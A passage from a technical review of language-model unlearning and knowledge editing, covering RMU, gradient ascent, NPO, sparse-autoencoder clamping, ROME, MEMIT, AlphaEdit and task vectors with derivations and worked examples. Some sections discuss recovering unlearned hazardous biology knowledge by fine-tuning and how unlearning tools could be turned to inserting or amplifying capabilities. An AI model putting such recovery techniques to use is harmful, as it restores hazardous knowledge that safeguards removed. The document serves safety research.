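Researchers have also modified RMU. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 version that adapts the length of the random target, because RMU can fail when the hazardous activations are already longer than the target. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still uses both RMU and this adaptive version as its main baselines. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU perturbs all parts of an activation alike, even where hazardous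 and ordinary knowledge overlap, and proposes perturbing selected features instead. That would make the disruption more precise, but it would not give the model new knowledge to replace what was disrupted.

### Losses on the model's output

Gradient ascent is older and simpler. It lowers the probability π_θ that a model with weights θ gives to the answers in the forget set, by minimizing

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

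The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training to reduce it has no end point. The gradient makes this worse because it is close to zero while the model is sure of the answer and grows as the answer's probability falls, so the updates are largest when little is left to forget.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which gradient ascent on Harry Potter text drove the perplexity of OPT-2.7B to around 10⁷¹. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would score 50,000, so this one had become confidently wrong.

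Gradient difference adds the usual training loss on the retain set, with a weight λ:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = L_{\text{GA}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_r}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This gives training a reason to preserve other knowledge, but the two gradients can differ greatly in size. If the forget gradient is ten times as long as the retain gradient, the update mostly follows the forget gradient, however much it damages the rest. One remedy is to divide each gradient by its own length before combining them:

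$$g = \frac{g_r}{\lVert g_r \rVert} - \frac{g_f}{\lVert g_f \rVert}$$

Shankar and colleagues report that this variant, called NGDiff, kept general ability 40% higher than ordinary gradient difference did on Llama 2 7B, with a comparable amount of forgetting. NGDiff also adjusts the learning rate automatically, so normalization may not explain the whole improvement.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits the push itself. It treats the forget-set answer as a response that people dislike and compares its probability with the probability under the original model, π_0:

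$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Differentiating this gives the gradient of L_GA for each example, multiplied by

$$\frac{2 r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start, r and the factor are both 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. If β is 1 and the answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, the factor is about 0.18. The factor shrinks as the model forgets, which makes a collapse less likely.

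NPO has a different weakness, which Shankar and colleagues call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one answer raises that of others, some of which may be paraphrases. A model could become less likely to complete "The Space Needle is" with "in Seattle" and more likely to complete it with "in Washington's largest city". This can happen with any method that only lowers the probability of particular strings.

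A more basic reason to doubt that these losses remove knowledge is that reversing the sign of the gradient doesn't run training backwards, because each training step changed weights that earlier steps had shaped. Shankar and colleagues cite a proof that gradient ascent systematically fails to produce forgetting in networks with more parameters than they need to fit their data. They classify gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO as methods that suppress behaviour.

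These unlearning losses add little to the methods for inserting knowledge. Gradient ascent with its sign reversed is ordinary fine-tuning, which developers already use to teach models new material. The survey also lists hybrid methods that supposedly combine erasure with "targeted knowledge insertion", but in its example, Forget-for-Get, the second step reinforces material from the retain set, which the model already knew.

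The safeguards around the losses are more useful. Normalizing two competing gradients makes as much sense when one comes from new material and the other from old. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds another safeguard, using localization to find the neurons that should stay unchanged. The method scores each feed-forward weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient on ordinary instructions. It ranks neurons by these scores, freezes the top 80%, and trains the rest by gradient ascent on harmful replies. The loss has a floor, so training stops once those replies are unlikely enough.

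When Li, Shi and colleagues did this to Llama 2 7B Chat in feed-forward layers 8 to 12 only, average accuracy on general tests fell by about 0.15%, while their safety measure, the success rate of a jailbreak attack, improved more than fourfold. This is stronger evidence that the model stopped giving harmful replies than that it lost the knowledge behind them. Someone could freeze the same neurons and train the remaining 20% on something new, but they didn't try this, and it isn't obvious that those neurons would have room for much.

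### Switching off features

Both kinds of training change weights in ways that are hard to inspect. A sparse autoencoder offers a more readable target. It is a small separate network, trained to rewrite a model's activation x as a sum of a few components drawn from a large set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each d_i is a fixed direction, b is a constant vector, and f_i(x) measures how strongly feature i is active. The training objective rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few active features. For Gemma 2 2B, Farrell and colleagues used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, of which around 59 were active at a typical token. Many features respond to a theme that people can recognize by reading the text that activates them most.

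To choose features for unlearning, Farrell and colleagues counted how often each one was active on biology papers related to WMDP and on Wikipedia text. They discarded any feature that was active on more than about 1% of the Wikipedia tokens, ranked the others by how often they fired on the biology papers, and took the top 10, 20 or 50. They then changed the activation whenever a chosen feature fired:

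$$x' = x - \big(f_i(x) + c\big)\, d_i \quad \text{if } f_i(x) > 0$$

With c = 0, this sets the feature to zero. A positive c sets it to −c, a negative value that never occurs in normal operation.

The first experiment used a single feature in Gemma 2B that fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. Before the feature was changed, the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats correctly, giving A more than 99% probability. Setting the feature to zero or −5 made no noticeable difference. Between −10 and −15, probability began to move from A to C, and by about −20 the model gave C more than 99% probability. Scores on unrelated subjects held up until −30.

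Zeroing may have failed because other features or later layers carried the same information, which would be another case of the redundancy that complicates localization. The outcome at −20 doesn't look like ignorance either. When Farrell and colleagues shuffled the four options into all 24 orders, the edited model was wrong in 19. Guessing would give about 18 wrong answers, so the count alone is weak evidence, but a model that gives a wrong answer with near certainty isn't guessing. They raise the possibility that the intervention replaces the old information with something else.

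They compared changing several features at once with RMU on Gemma 2 2B. To exclude lucky guesses, they scored only biology questions that the model had answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answer options. For Gemma 2B, this rule had cut 1,273 questions to 172. Both methods could reach similarly low biology scores. The feature method did more damage than RMU to performance on unrelated multiple-choice subjects, but less to the prediction of ordinary web text. Changing 10 features worked better on web text than changing 20 or 50.

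One of their controls tests whether the features' content matters. They kept the original features as detectors, but whenever one fired, they pushed the activation along the direction of a randomly chosen feature instead. In Gemma 2 2B this weakened the unlearning considerably, so the specific directions mattered. In Gemma 2B the random directions worked just as well, so the autoencoder may only have been detecting biology and disrupting whatever came next, as Arditi and Chughtai suspected of RMU.

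Farrell and colleagues concluded that either autoencoders or the interventions would have to change a lot before the approach could succeed. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is more optimistic. It also uses Gemma 2 2B but tests it on all 1,273 biology questions, and it argues that RMU is harder to interpret and takes more compute. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the full set includes many questions that a small model gets right by luck. The feature method also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without it.

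### Why turning a feature up doesn't add knowledge

The same equation can also set a feature to a large positive value, which makes the model respond as though the feature's theme were strongly present. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Researchers could amplify a feature found for unlearning in the same way, without any further search.

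Amplifying a feature can't supply facts that the model never learned. It adds more of a fixed direction d_i to the activation, and the later layers respond to that direction with the weights they already have. Amplifying a virology feature might steer an answer towards virology, and might even help the model use knowledge it usually fails to bring up, but it can't retrieve a laboratory protocol that the weights don't encode. Amplification can therefore raise a test score without inserting any knowledge.

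Connecting two features is one way to store something new with these parts. Suppose one feature responds to an invented author and another stands for Paris. A rule that strengthens the Paris feature whenever the author feature fires could make the model say that the author was born there. This information wasn't in the model before, but it is in the rule, which a person wrote. In effect, the first feature is a key and the direction of the second is a value. Farrell and colleagues' control with random directions already had this structure, but with an arbitrary value. The Paris rule would also be crude, since it would bring up Paris whenever anyone mentioned the author.

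### Locating first, then misdirecting

Tian and Zhou combine localization with RMU, and their search works by amplification. They freeze Zephyr's weights and give each attention head i in layer l a set of trainable multipliers A, one for each number in its output z:

$$z^{(l,i)} \leftarrow \big(1 + A^{(l,i)}\big) \odot z^{(l,i)}$$

The symbol ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication. They train the multipliers to make the model better at predicting the hazardous text, with a penalty that keeps most multipliers small. They then select the heads whose multipliers change most. The highest scores were concentrated in layers 5 to 9, around the layer where RMU usually intervenes.

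Training then alternates between two steps. The first is ordinary RMU on the model's weights. The second freezes the weights and searches for small additions to the selected heads' outputs that would restore the original model's predictions on hazardous text. Unlearning is meant to survive such disturbances. But the paper describes the first step as running without the additions, so it's not entirely clear how the second step makes the weights more robust.

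They tested the method by fine-tuning each unlearned model on samples from the biology forget set. The table gives the percentage of WMDP biology questions answered wrongly. Guessing would get 75% wrong, and the original model got 35.4% wrong.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After 10 samples | After 20 samples | After 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.1 | 39.2 | 38.3 | 36.4 |
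| NPO | 70.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| RMU | 70.9 | 51.6 | 38.2 | 36.1 |
| RMU with selected heads | 70.1 | 66.7 | 54.6 | 42.2 |

The combined method causes no more forgetting than RMU at first, but the forgetting takes longer to undo. Even so, 50 samples restored most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that much of the knowledge remained in the weights.

Selecting the heads explains only part of the advantage. Between the start of fine-tuning and the 25th sample, the error rate fell from 70.1% to 53.4% with the selected heads, from 69.2% to 45.1% with a random quarter of the heads, and from 63.9% to 54.8% with all the heads. Selection therefore improved the initial forgetting compared with disturbing every head, but disturbing every head protected about as much against relearning. The 1.4-point gap between selected heads and all heads after 25 samples is too small to interpret, since the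 combined method's score rose by 0.8 points after the first five samples.

The search step is the part of this method most relevant to adding capabilities. It resembles LoFiT, a 2024 fine-tuning method that Tian and Zhou cite as a basis for their approach, and it trains a set of multipliers to make the model better at predicting hazardous text. Tian and Zhou use these multipliers only to rank heads, but keeping them active would make the model more likely to produce that text before any unlearning.

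## The case that removing and writing knowledge are one operation

A feed-forward layer multiplies every key it receives by its weights and adds the result to the model's state. It always returns a result, even if that result is a vector of zeros. To remove a fact from the layer, we therefore have to choose what it should return for the fact's key instead. Once we've chosen, the task is the same as writing a new fact.

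Li and colleagues start from a claim about behaviour, that unlearning is an edit whose new answer is "I don't know". A stronger claim, about the weights, is that the same formula gives both the change that removes a fact and the change that replaces it, with only one vector different.

### The rank-one edit

The formula comes from ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the single-layer method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022 together with causal tracing. ROME uses the layer-wide version of the key-value reading, in which a feed-forward layer's second weight matrix W returns the value Wk for the key k. Suppose W already stores many pairs, with their keys as the columns of K and their values as the columns of V. ROME assumes that training has made W the matrix that fits these pairs with the least squared error, which implies

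$$W C = V K^\top, \qquad C = K K^\top$$

C measures how heavily the stored keys use each direction. Researchers can estimate it by running Wikipedia text through the model, since nobody has a list of the model's keys. This works because C depends only on averages.

We now want a matrix W′ that returns a new value v\* for one key k and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as possible:

$$\text{minimize } \lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k = v^*$$

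The solution takes three steps:

1. Attach a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to W′ to zero. This gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ.
2. Subtract the equation for the old matrix, WC = VKᵀ. What remains is (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.
3. Multiply both sides by k and use the constraint. This gives v\* = Wk + Λ(kᵀC⁻¹k), which we can solve for Λ.

Putting Λ back into the second step gives the edit:

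$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

The change is rank one, meaning that it is a column multiplied by a row. The column is the gap between the target value v\* and the value the layer returns now. The row determines how strongly the change affects each key, and it depends only on k and C. Since v\* appears only in the column, choosing a layer, computing the key and limiting damage to other facts work the same way whether v\* stands for "Paris", a refusal or nothing.

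In a real model, ROME computes k by averaging the layer's key at the last token of the subject's name, with different random texts placed before the name. It then uses gradient descent to find v\*, the layer output at that token that makes the model most likely to give the new answer. A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", to preserve the model's knowledge of what the building is. To unlearn the location, one runs the same search with a refusal as the new answer.

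Setting v\* to zero would be a crude way to remove a fact, although it looks purer. It would delete everything the layer contributes about the Space Needle, including that it is a tower. The model computes the key at the subject's last token, before it processes what the prompt asks, so it uses the same key for every question about the building.

### A worked example

A two-row matrix can show how writing and erasing compare. Let W have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), let C be the identity matrix, and let the key be k = (1, 0). The layer returns (2, 0) for this key, and we can treat that output as the old fact. Since kᵀC⁻¹k is 1, the row in the formula is (1, 0).

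To see the side effects, we also need a second key, (0.6, 0.8). It has length 1 and overlaps with k, as the keys for two similar buildings might. Before any edit, the layer returns (1.2, 0.8) for this key.

| | Writing v\* = (0, 3) | Erasing with v\* = (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, v\* − Wk | (−2, 3) | (−2, 0) |
| Rows of the change | (−2, 0) and (3, 0) | (−2, 0) and (0, 0) |
| Rows of the new matrix | (0, 0) and (3, 1) | (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
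| New output for k | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| New output for (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2.6) | (0, 0.8) |

Both edits give k the intended value, and both disturb the overlapping key. In each case, the disturbance is 0.6 times the distance between k's old and new values, because the two keys overlap by 0.6. Erasing does less harm here only because zero is closer to the old value than (0, 3) is. Writing (2, 1) would have disturbed the overlapping key less than erasing did.

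### Many facts at once

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands together. Exact constraints are no longer practical at that scale, since thousands of them would probably conflict or badly damage the model, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains. MEMIT therefore treats the new pairs like the old ones, as targets to fit with a small squared error. With the new keys as the columns of K₁, the new values as the columns of V₁ and C₀ for the old keys, the change Δ minimizes

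$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero and subtracting the equation for the old matrix, as before, gives

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - W K_1$$

R contains the gaps, one column per fact, and is again the only term that includes the target values. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over a text sample, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets the weight of old facts relative to new ones.

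Giving up the exact constraint means that an edit stops short of its target. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, work out by how much for a single fact:

$$\Delta k = \frac{E}{1+E}\,(v^* - Wk), \qquad E = k^\top C_0^{-1} k$$

They call E the editability of the key. In the worked example, with C₀ equal to the identity matrix, E is 1 and the edit moves the output half way to its target. Writing (0, 3) then gives (1, 1.5), and erasing gives (1, 0). The fraction depends on the key and not on the target, so a fact that is hard to overwrite is equally hard to erase. This supports the view that the two are one operation. But both results keep half of the old fact. That may be acceptable to an editor, because the new answer only has to beat the old one, but not to someone who wants the old fact gone.

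MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J). It first finds the state after layer 8 that would produce the new answer. Layer 3 then covers a sixth of the distance to that state, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 covers the rest. The six contributions are equal if each layer delivers its full share, and later layers can make up part of the difference if an earlier one falls short.

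Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues tested MEMIT by writing 10,000 real facts into GPT-J. The model's accuracy on questions about these facts rose from 26.4% to 96.7%, or 89.7% when the questions were rephrased. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, reached only 21.0% on the new facts and reduced accuracy on unrelated ones to 0.9%.

### Protecting what should stay

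MEMIT balances preserving old facts against writing new ones, so a large batch of edits can still damage the old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes this trade-off by allowing only changes that don't affect the keys to be preserved. If K₀ holds those keys, any change Δ to the weights W with ΔK₀ = 0 leaves their outputs unchanged, because (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀. Such changes lie in the null space of K₀. A projection matrix P turns any change into one of this kind by removing the part that would affect the preserved keys.

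In the worked example, suppose we want to preserve the output for q = (0.6, 0.8). The projection P = I − qqᵀ has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), so Pk = (0.64, −0.48). We divide this by kᵀPk = 0.64 so that the edit still reaches its target. The resulting row, (1, −0.75), replaces (1, 0) in the formula.

| | Writing v\* = (0, 3) | Erasing with v\* = (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the projected change | (−2, 1.5) and (3, −2.25) | (−2, 1.5) and (0, 0) |
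| Rows of the new matrix | (0, 1.5) and (3, −1.25) | (0, 1.5) and (0, 1) |
| New output for k | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| New output for (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8) |

The neighbour now keeps its old output under both edits, but each change must be 1.25 times as large as before. The required change grows quickly as the keys become more alike. If the overlap were 0.95 instead of 0.6, it would be about 3.2 times as large as without protection. If k lay entirely within the protected directions, no edit that leaves those directions unchanged could alter the output for k.

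The larger change must affect the output for other keys. The original write didn't affect the key (0, 1), which doesn't overlap with k, but the projected write changes that key's output from (0, 1) to (1.5, −1.25). A two-dimensional layer has no other direction in which to make the change, but a real layer has many more. Liu and colleagues examined a layer of Llama 3 8B whose keys have 14,336 dimensions and found that the average strength of the keys across directions was close to zero, which means that ordinary text hardly uses many of those directions.

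Fang and colleagues estimate the protected directions from 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia. Few directions are completely unused, so they treat a direction as free if its measured strength is below 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only keys that resemble the sample. AlphaEdit's full update is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top P \left(A P + I\right)^{-1}, \qquad A = K_1 K_1^\top + K_p K_p^\top$$

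where K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits don't disturb them. The identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large changes, which again makes edits stop somewhat short. The worked example leaves the penalty out.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, made in batches of 100, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. The share of questions about similar subjects on which the model still did well fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit did much better on both measures, but it still lost more than 20 points on similar subjects, despite the proof that preserved knowledge stays unchanged. On GPT-J, MEMIT nearly matched AlphaEdit at writing the new facts, with 98.6% against 99.8%. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced these AlphaEdit scores closely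 but found that its advantage didn't carry over evenly to newer model families and that performance declined after around 5,000 edits.

ROME and MEMIT are now mainly reference points, although *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT to represent the whole locate-then-edit family. Newer methods mostly refine AlphaEdit's idea. According to Liu and colleagues, BetaEdit deals with the leakage caused by using an approximate null space. Their own method, GEDIT, freezes the directions that carry most of the variation in the model's keys and adjusts the penalty for each edit so that easy and hard edits go equally far toward their targets. At their example editability of 2, each edit would cover two thirds of the distance to its target, deliberately leaving a third of the old value in place.

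### Adding and subtracting task vectors

The rank-one formula needs a subject, a key and an answer, which a skill doesn't have. Task vectors need only examples. Ilharco and colleagues introduced them in 2023, and Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, build an unlearning method on them. One fine-tunes a model with weights θ on chosen data, which gives new weights θ_ft. The task vector is the difference between the two, with one number for every weight in the model:

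$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta, \qquad \theta_{\text{add}} = \theta + \lambda\tau, \qquad \theta_{\text{remove}} = \theta - \lambda\tau$$

Adding the vector with λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it is meant to remove what the fine-tuning would have strengthened. Anyone who wants to remove a skill this way must first train a model that is better at it, so the first half of the procedure is ordinary knowledge insertion.

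The worked example also shows that the symmetry is less exact for task vectors. Suppose fine-tuning on the old fact strengthens the output for k from (2, 0) to (3, 0). The task vector then has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Subtracting it once leaves (1, 0), half of the old value. Subtracting it twice gives (0, 0), as the rank-one edit does. Subtracting it three times gives (−1, 0), which reverses the old value instead of erasing it. The right multiplier λ depends on how much the fine-tuning strengthened the old fact, which can't be read from the vector, so researchers have to find λ by testing.

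The vector must also come from training on the knowledge to be removed. Subtracting the change that wrote (0, 3) from the original matrix would make the output for k (4, −3), with twice as much of the old value as before. If the model already knows the material perfectly, the task vector would be short and unreliable because of the vanishing gradient that Tian and colleagues avoided with random answers.

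Even so, task vectors have an advantage over gradient ascent, because fine-tuning on the forget set lowers a loss that can't go below zero. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove for logistic regression, a much simpler model, that the task-vector method converges and gradient ascent does not.

Subtracting several vectors in turn can undo earlier removals. *CATA* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made models that match images with text forget one class of image after another, and accuracy on the classes removed early had partly recovered by the end. If removing the first class lowers a weight by 0.3 and removing a later one raises it by 0.2, the weight ends up only 0.1 below where it started. CATA's remedy keeps the largest 30% of each vector's entries, takes a vote on the sign at every weight, and averages only the entries that agree with the majority. TIES-Merging (Yadav and colleagues, 2023) uses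 the same three steps to add skills by combining models fine-tuned for different tasks.

### Editing methods tested as unlearning methods

If removing and writing knowledge are one operation, editing methods should be good at unlearning with little modification. Li and colleagues tested this by using five editing methods to replace the model's answers with refusals and comparing them with four unlearning methods. One of the unlearning methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), also trains the model to refuse, but it uses ordinary gradient descent.

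The experiments used two kinds of knowledge. The first was real-world facts that the models had learned in pretraining, covered by 217 questions, of which 40 were to be forgotten. The second was a set of 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts. The models were fine-tuned on these until they answered perfectly, and then made to forget 20. The score is Rouge-1, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's reply, so after unlearning it should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set. Before unlearning, Llama 2 7B scored 0.82 on the real-world facts and 1.00 on the contracts.

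| Method | Real-world facts: forget | Real-world facts: retain | Contracts: forget | Contracts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unlearning methods* | | | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| *Editing methods* | | | | |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
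| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

On the real-world facts, AlphaEdit removed more of the targeted knowledge than gradient difference, the best of the unlearning methods, and preserved more of the rest. It still removed more when the questions were reworded, with its forget score rising from 0.08 to 0.14 while gradient difference's rose from 0.30 to 0.42. Gradient difference also trained on the retain set, which the editing methods didn't use.

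The order was reversed on the contracts, where AlphaEdit's retain score was only 0.25 and gradient difference's was 0.80. Li and colleagues suggest that models may hold pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge in different ways. The worked example suggests another explanation. Contracts have much the same wording, so their keys probably overlap heavily, and invented contracts don't appear in the Wikipedia sample that AlphaEdit normally uses to decide what to protect. If so, the edits also altered similar contracts that weren't protected, and a better sample of preserved keys might solve much of the problem.

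The result for real-world facts doesn't hold for every model either. Li and colleagues combine the two scores by subtracting the forget score from the retain score and adding 1, so a perfect method would get 2. On Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit gets 1.61 and gradient difference gets 1.32. On Mistral 7B, the same calculation gives 1.40 for AlphaEdit and 1.52 for gradient difference. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a good editing method can compete with unlearning methods, but not that editing methods are generally better. Small differences also mean little with only 40 questions to forget.

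ROME and MEMIT both severely damaged the model on both kinds of knowledge. Li and colleagues attribute this to the number of edits, which shifted the weights too far. Their remedy, query merging, joins several questions into one and gives it a single refusal. Merging the 80 questions to forget in groups of five reduced the number of edits to 16. The combined scores rose to 1.62 for ROME and 1.63 for MEMIT, about the same as AlphaEdit's 1.64 and slightly above gradient difference's 1.60.

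Query merging works because "I don't know" is an acceptable answer to all the questions. It would be useless for writing facts, since questions about where the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower are need different answers. In this respect unlearning is an easier special case of editing, because the new value carries no information about the individual fact. A method that works for unlearning may therefore not work for editing in general.

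The tools in this comparison were developed for editing and later applied to unlearning. Meng and colleagues designed ROME and MEMIT to write facts, and Fang and colleagues designed AlphaEdit to keep many successive edits from damaging one another. Fang and colleagues credit AlphaEdit's projection procedure to Adam-NSCL, a 2021 method for continual learning. Li and colleagues added query merging and a way to choose better refusals. If removing and writing knowledge are one operation, advances in unlearning could also improve editing, but their experiment doesn't show an example of this.

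### Whether a refusal removes the fact

A refusal is new content. The edit trains the model to respond to a certain question with certain words, but the old fact may remain in the model, which would make the edit suppression. The rank-one formula gives some support to both sides. At the chosen key and layer, the edit does erase the old value. After either unprojected edit in the worked example, you can't tell from the new matrix that the first row used to begin with 2.

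However, the search for v\* finds a value that makes the whole model give the new answer while the other layers contribute what they did before. If some of those layers also add "Seattle", that value must be strong enough to outweigh them. The edit then succeeds while part of the fact remains elsewhere. MEMIT also stops short, which leaves part of the fact in the edited layers.

Protecting neighbours can also preserve traces of the old fact. For the overlapping key, the projection kept the output (1.2, 0.8), which was 0.6 times the old fact's value plus 0.8 times the original value for (0, 1). Anyone who knew the original value for (0, 1) could use this output to calculate the old fact's value. This would be far harder in a language model, but the more precisely an edit preserves closely related knowledge, the more information remains for reconstructing the old fact.

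We can tell from their design that two of the five editing methods don't remove knowledge. GRACE stores edits in a separate codebook of keys and values, and WISE stores them in a side memory made of additional weights. Both leave the original weights unchanged, so a person with access to the model could disconnect the addition and get the fact back. WISE produced the best refusals in the comparison even though it left the original knowledge in place.

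In *STEAM*, Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 locate-then-edit changes, such as one that moved the Eiffel Tower to London. They compared how the model processed each edited fact with how it processed facts it had learned normally that have the same answer, such as the location of Big Ben. The probability of "London" rose gradually through the layers for the ordinary facts, but for the edited fact it rose sharply in the middle layers and soon levelled off. The edited fact's internal states also followed a separate path from those of the ordinary facts. This agrees with the single example from Benz and colleagues, in which "Germany" appeared much earlier than the original answer had.

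Jeong and colleagues conclude that such edits create a shortcut to the target word. They did not test whether the old fact was still there, so the shortcut could have either replaced or bypassed it. Still, the finding weakens the view that editing writes knowledge in the way training does. A shortcut may be adequate for a refusal such as "I don't know", but it is a poor substitute for knowing a new location such as "London", which the model should also be able to use when it reasons about related questions.

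Li and colleagues' measurements don't settle the matter. Besides comparing words, they measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. On the real-world facts, this was 0.35 after AlphaEdit, the same as after GRACE, which had caused little forgetting. Taken at face value, the correct answer was about as likely after AlphaEdit as in a nearly unchanged model. But gradient ascent, which left the model unable to answer anything, scored 0.59, so the measure is hard to interpret. Two other measures, based on how highly the model ranked the right words, dropped clearly after AlphaEdit.

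AlphaEdit often didn't produce a refusal either. When Li and colleagues asked an edited model who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, it replied "204 years ago." That counts as successful unlearning because the reply isn't "Jane Austen", but the edit still failed because it was supposed to write a refusal. Having the model compose a suitable refusal for each question beforehand helped, but 20 human raters still gave AlphaEdit's replies only about 2 out of 5 for trustworthiness. AlphaEdit was the best method at stopping the old answer but was much less good at writing the new one, even though the two are a single step in the formula.

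## The case that located weights are not the weights to change

The rank-one formula works at any layer, so anyone who wants to rewrite or erase a fact has to choose a layer. Meng and colleagues chose using causal tracing, which measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers when researchers restore part of a corrupted computation. They edited layers where the average recovery was large, and the edits worked. Sceptics don't accept that the edits worked because those layers held the facts. They argue that finding where a model processes a fact doesn't tell you where to intervene, whether you want to remove the fact or write a new one.

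### Traces and edits compared fact by fact

Averages can't show whether each fact is best edited where its trace peaks. Even if traces peak and edits work best around layer 6 on average, a fact whose trace peaks at layer 18 might be just as easy to edit at layer 6 as any other fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared tracing and editing results fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already knew. Many of the traces peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

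For each fact, they used ROME to write a false answer at nine different layers, one at a time. If p is the probability of the new answer before the edit and p′ the probability afterwards, the edit's success is

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

so an edit that raises the new answer from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.90. They compared this with the tracing effect at the same layer, measured as the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers.

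If edits succeed because they change the weights where a fact is stored, facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there. The correlation was −0.13, which is weak and in the opposite direction. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

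One objection to the last comparison is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that one layer, which leaves little for anything else to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing tasks and three other methods (MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers), and some of these combinations left plenty of variation unexplained.

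| Editing task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added to the explained variation |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Restore the answer the model gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the right answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Get the right answer despite noise on the subject | 3.2 points |

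When Hase and colleagues erased facts by fine-tuning one layer, the choice of layer explained 64.3% of the variation. Adding the tracing effect raised this only to 64.6%, leaving more than a third unexplained. The tracing effect added the most for fact forcing, a task with little practical use that they designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, including the noise on the subject.

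They also checked whether the facts were too spread out for location to matter. In 74 cases the trace was concentrated in a few layers, and for these the tracing effect added 0.2 points. Locating facts by setting states to zero instead of restoring them gave the same outcome. This second check is useful because restoration and removal tests can disagree when a network has redundant parts.

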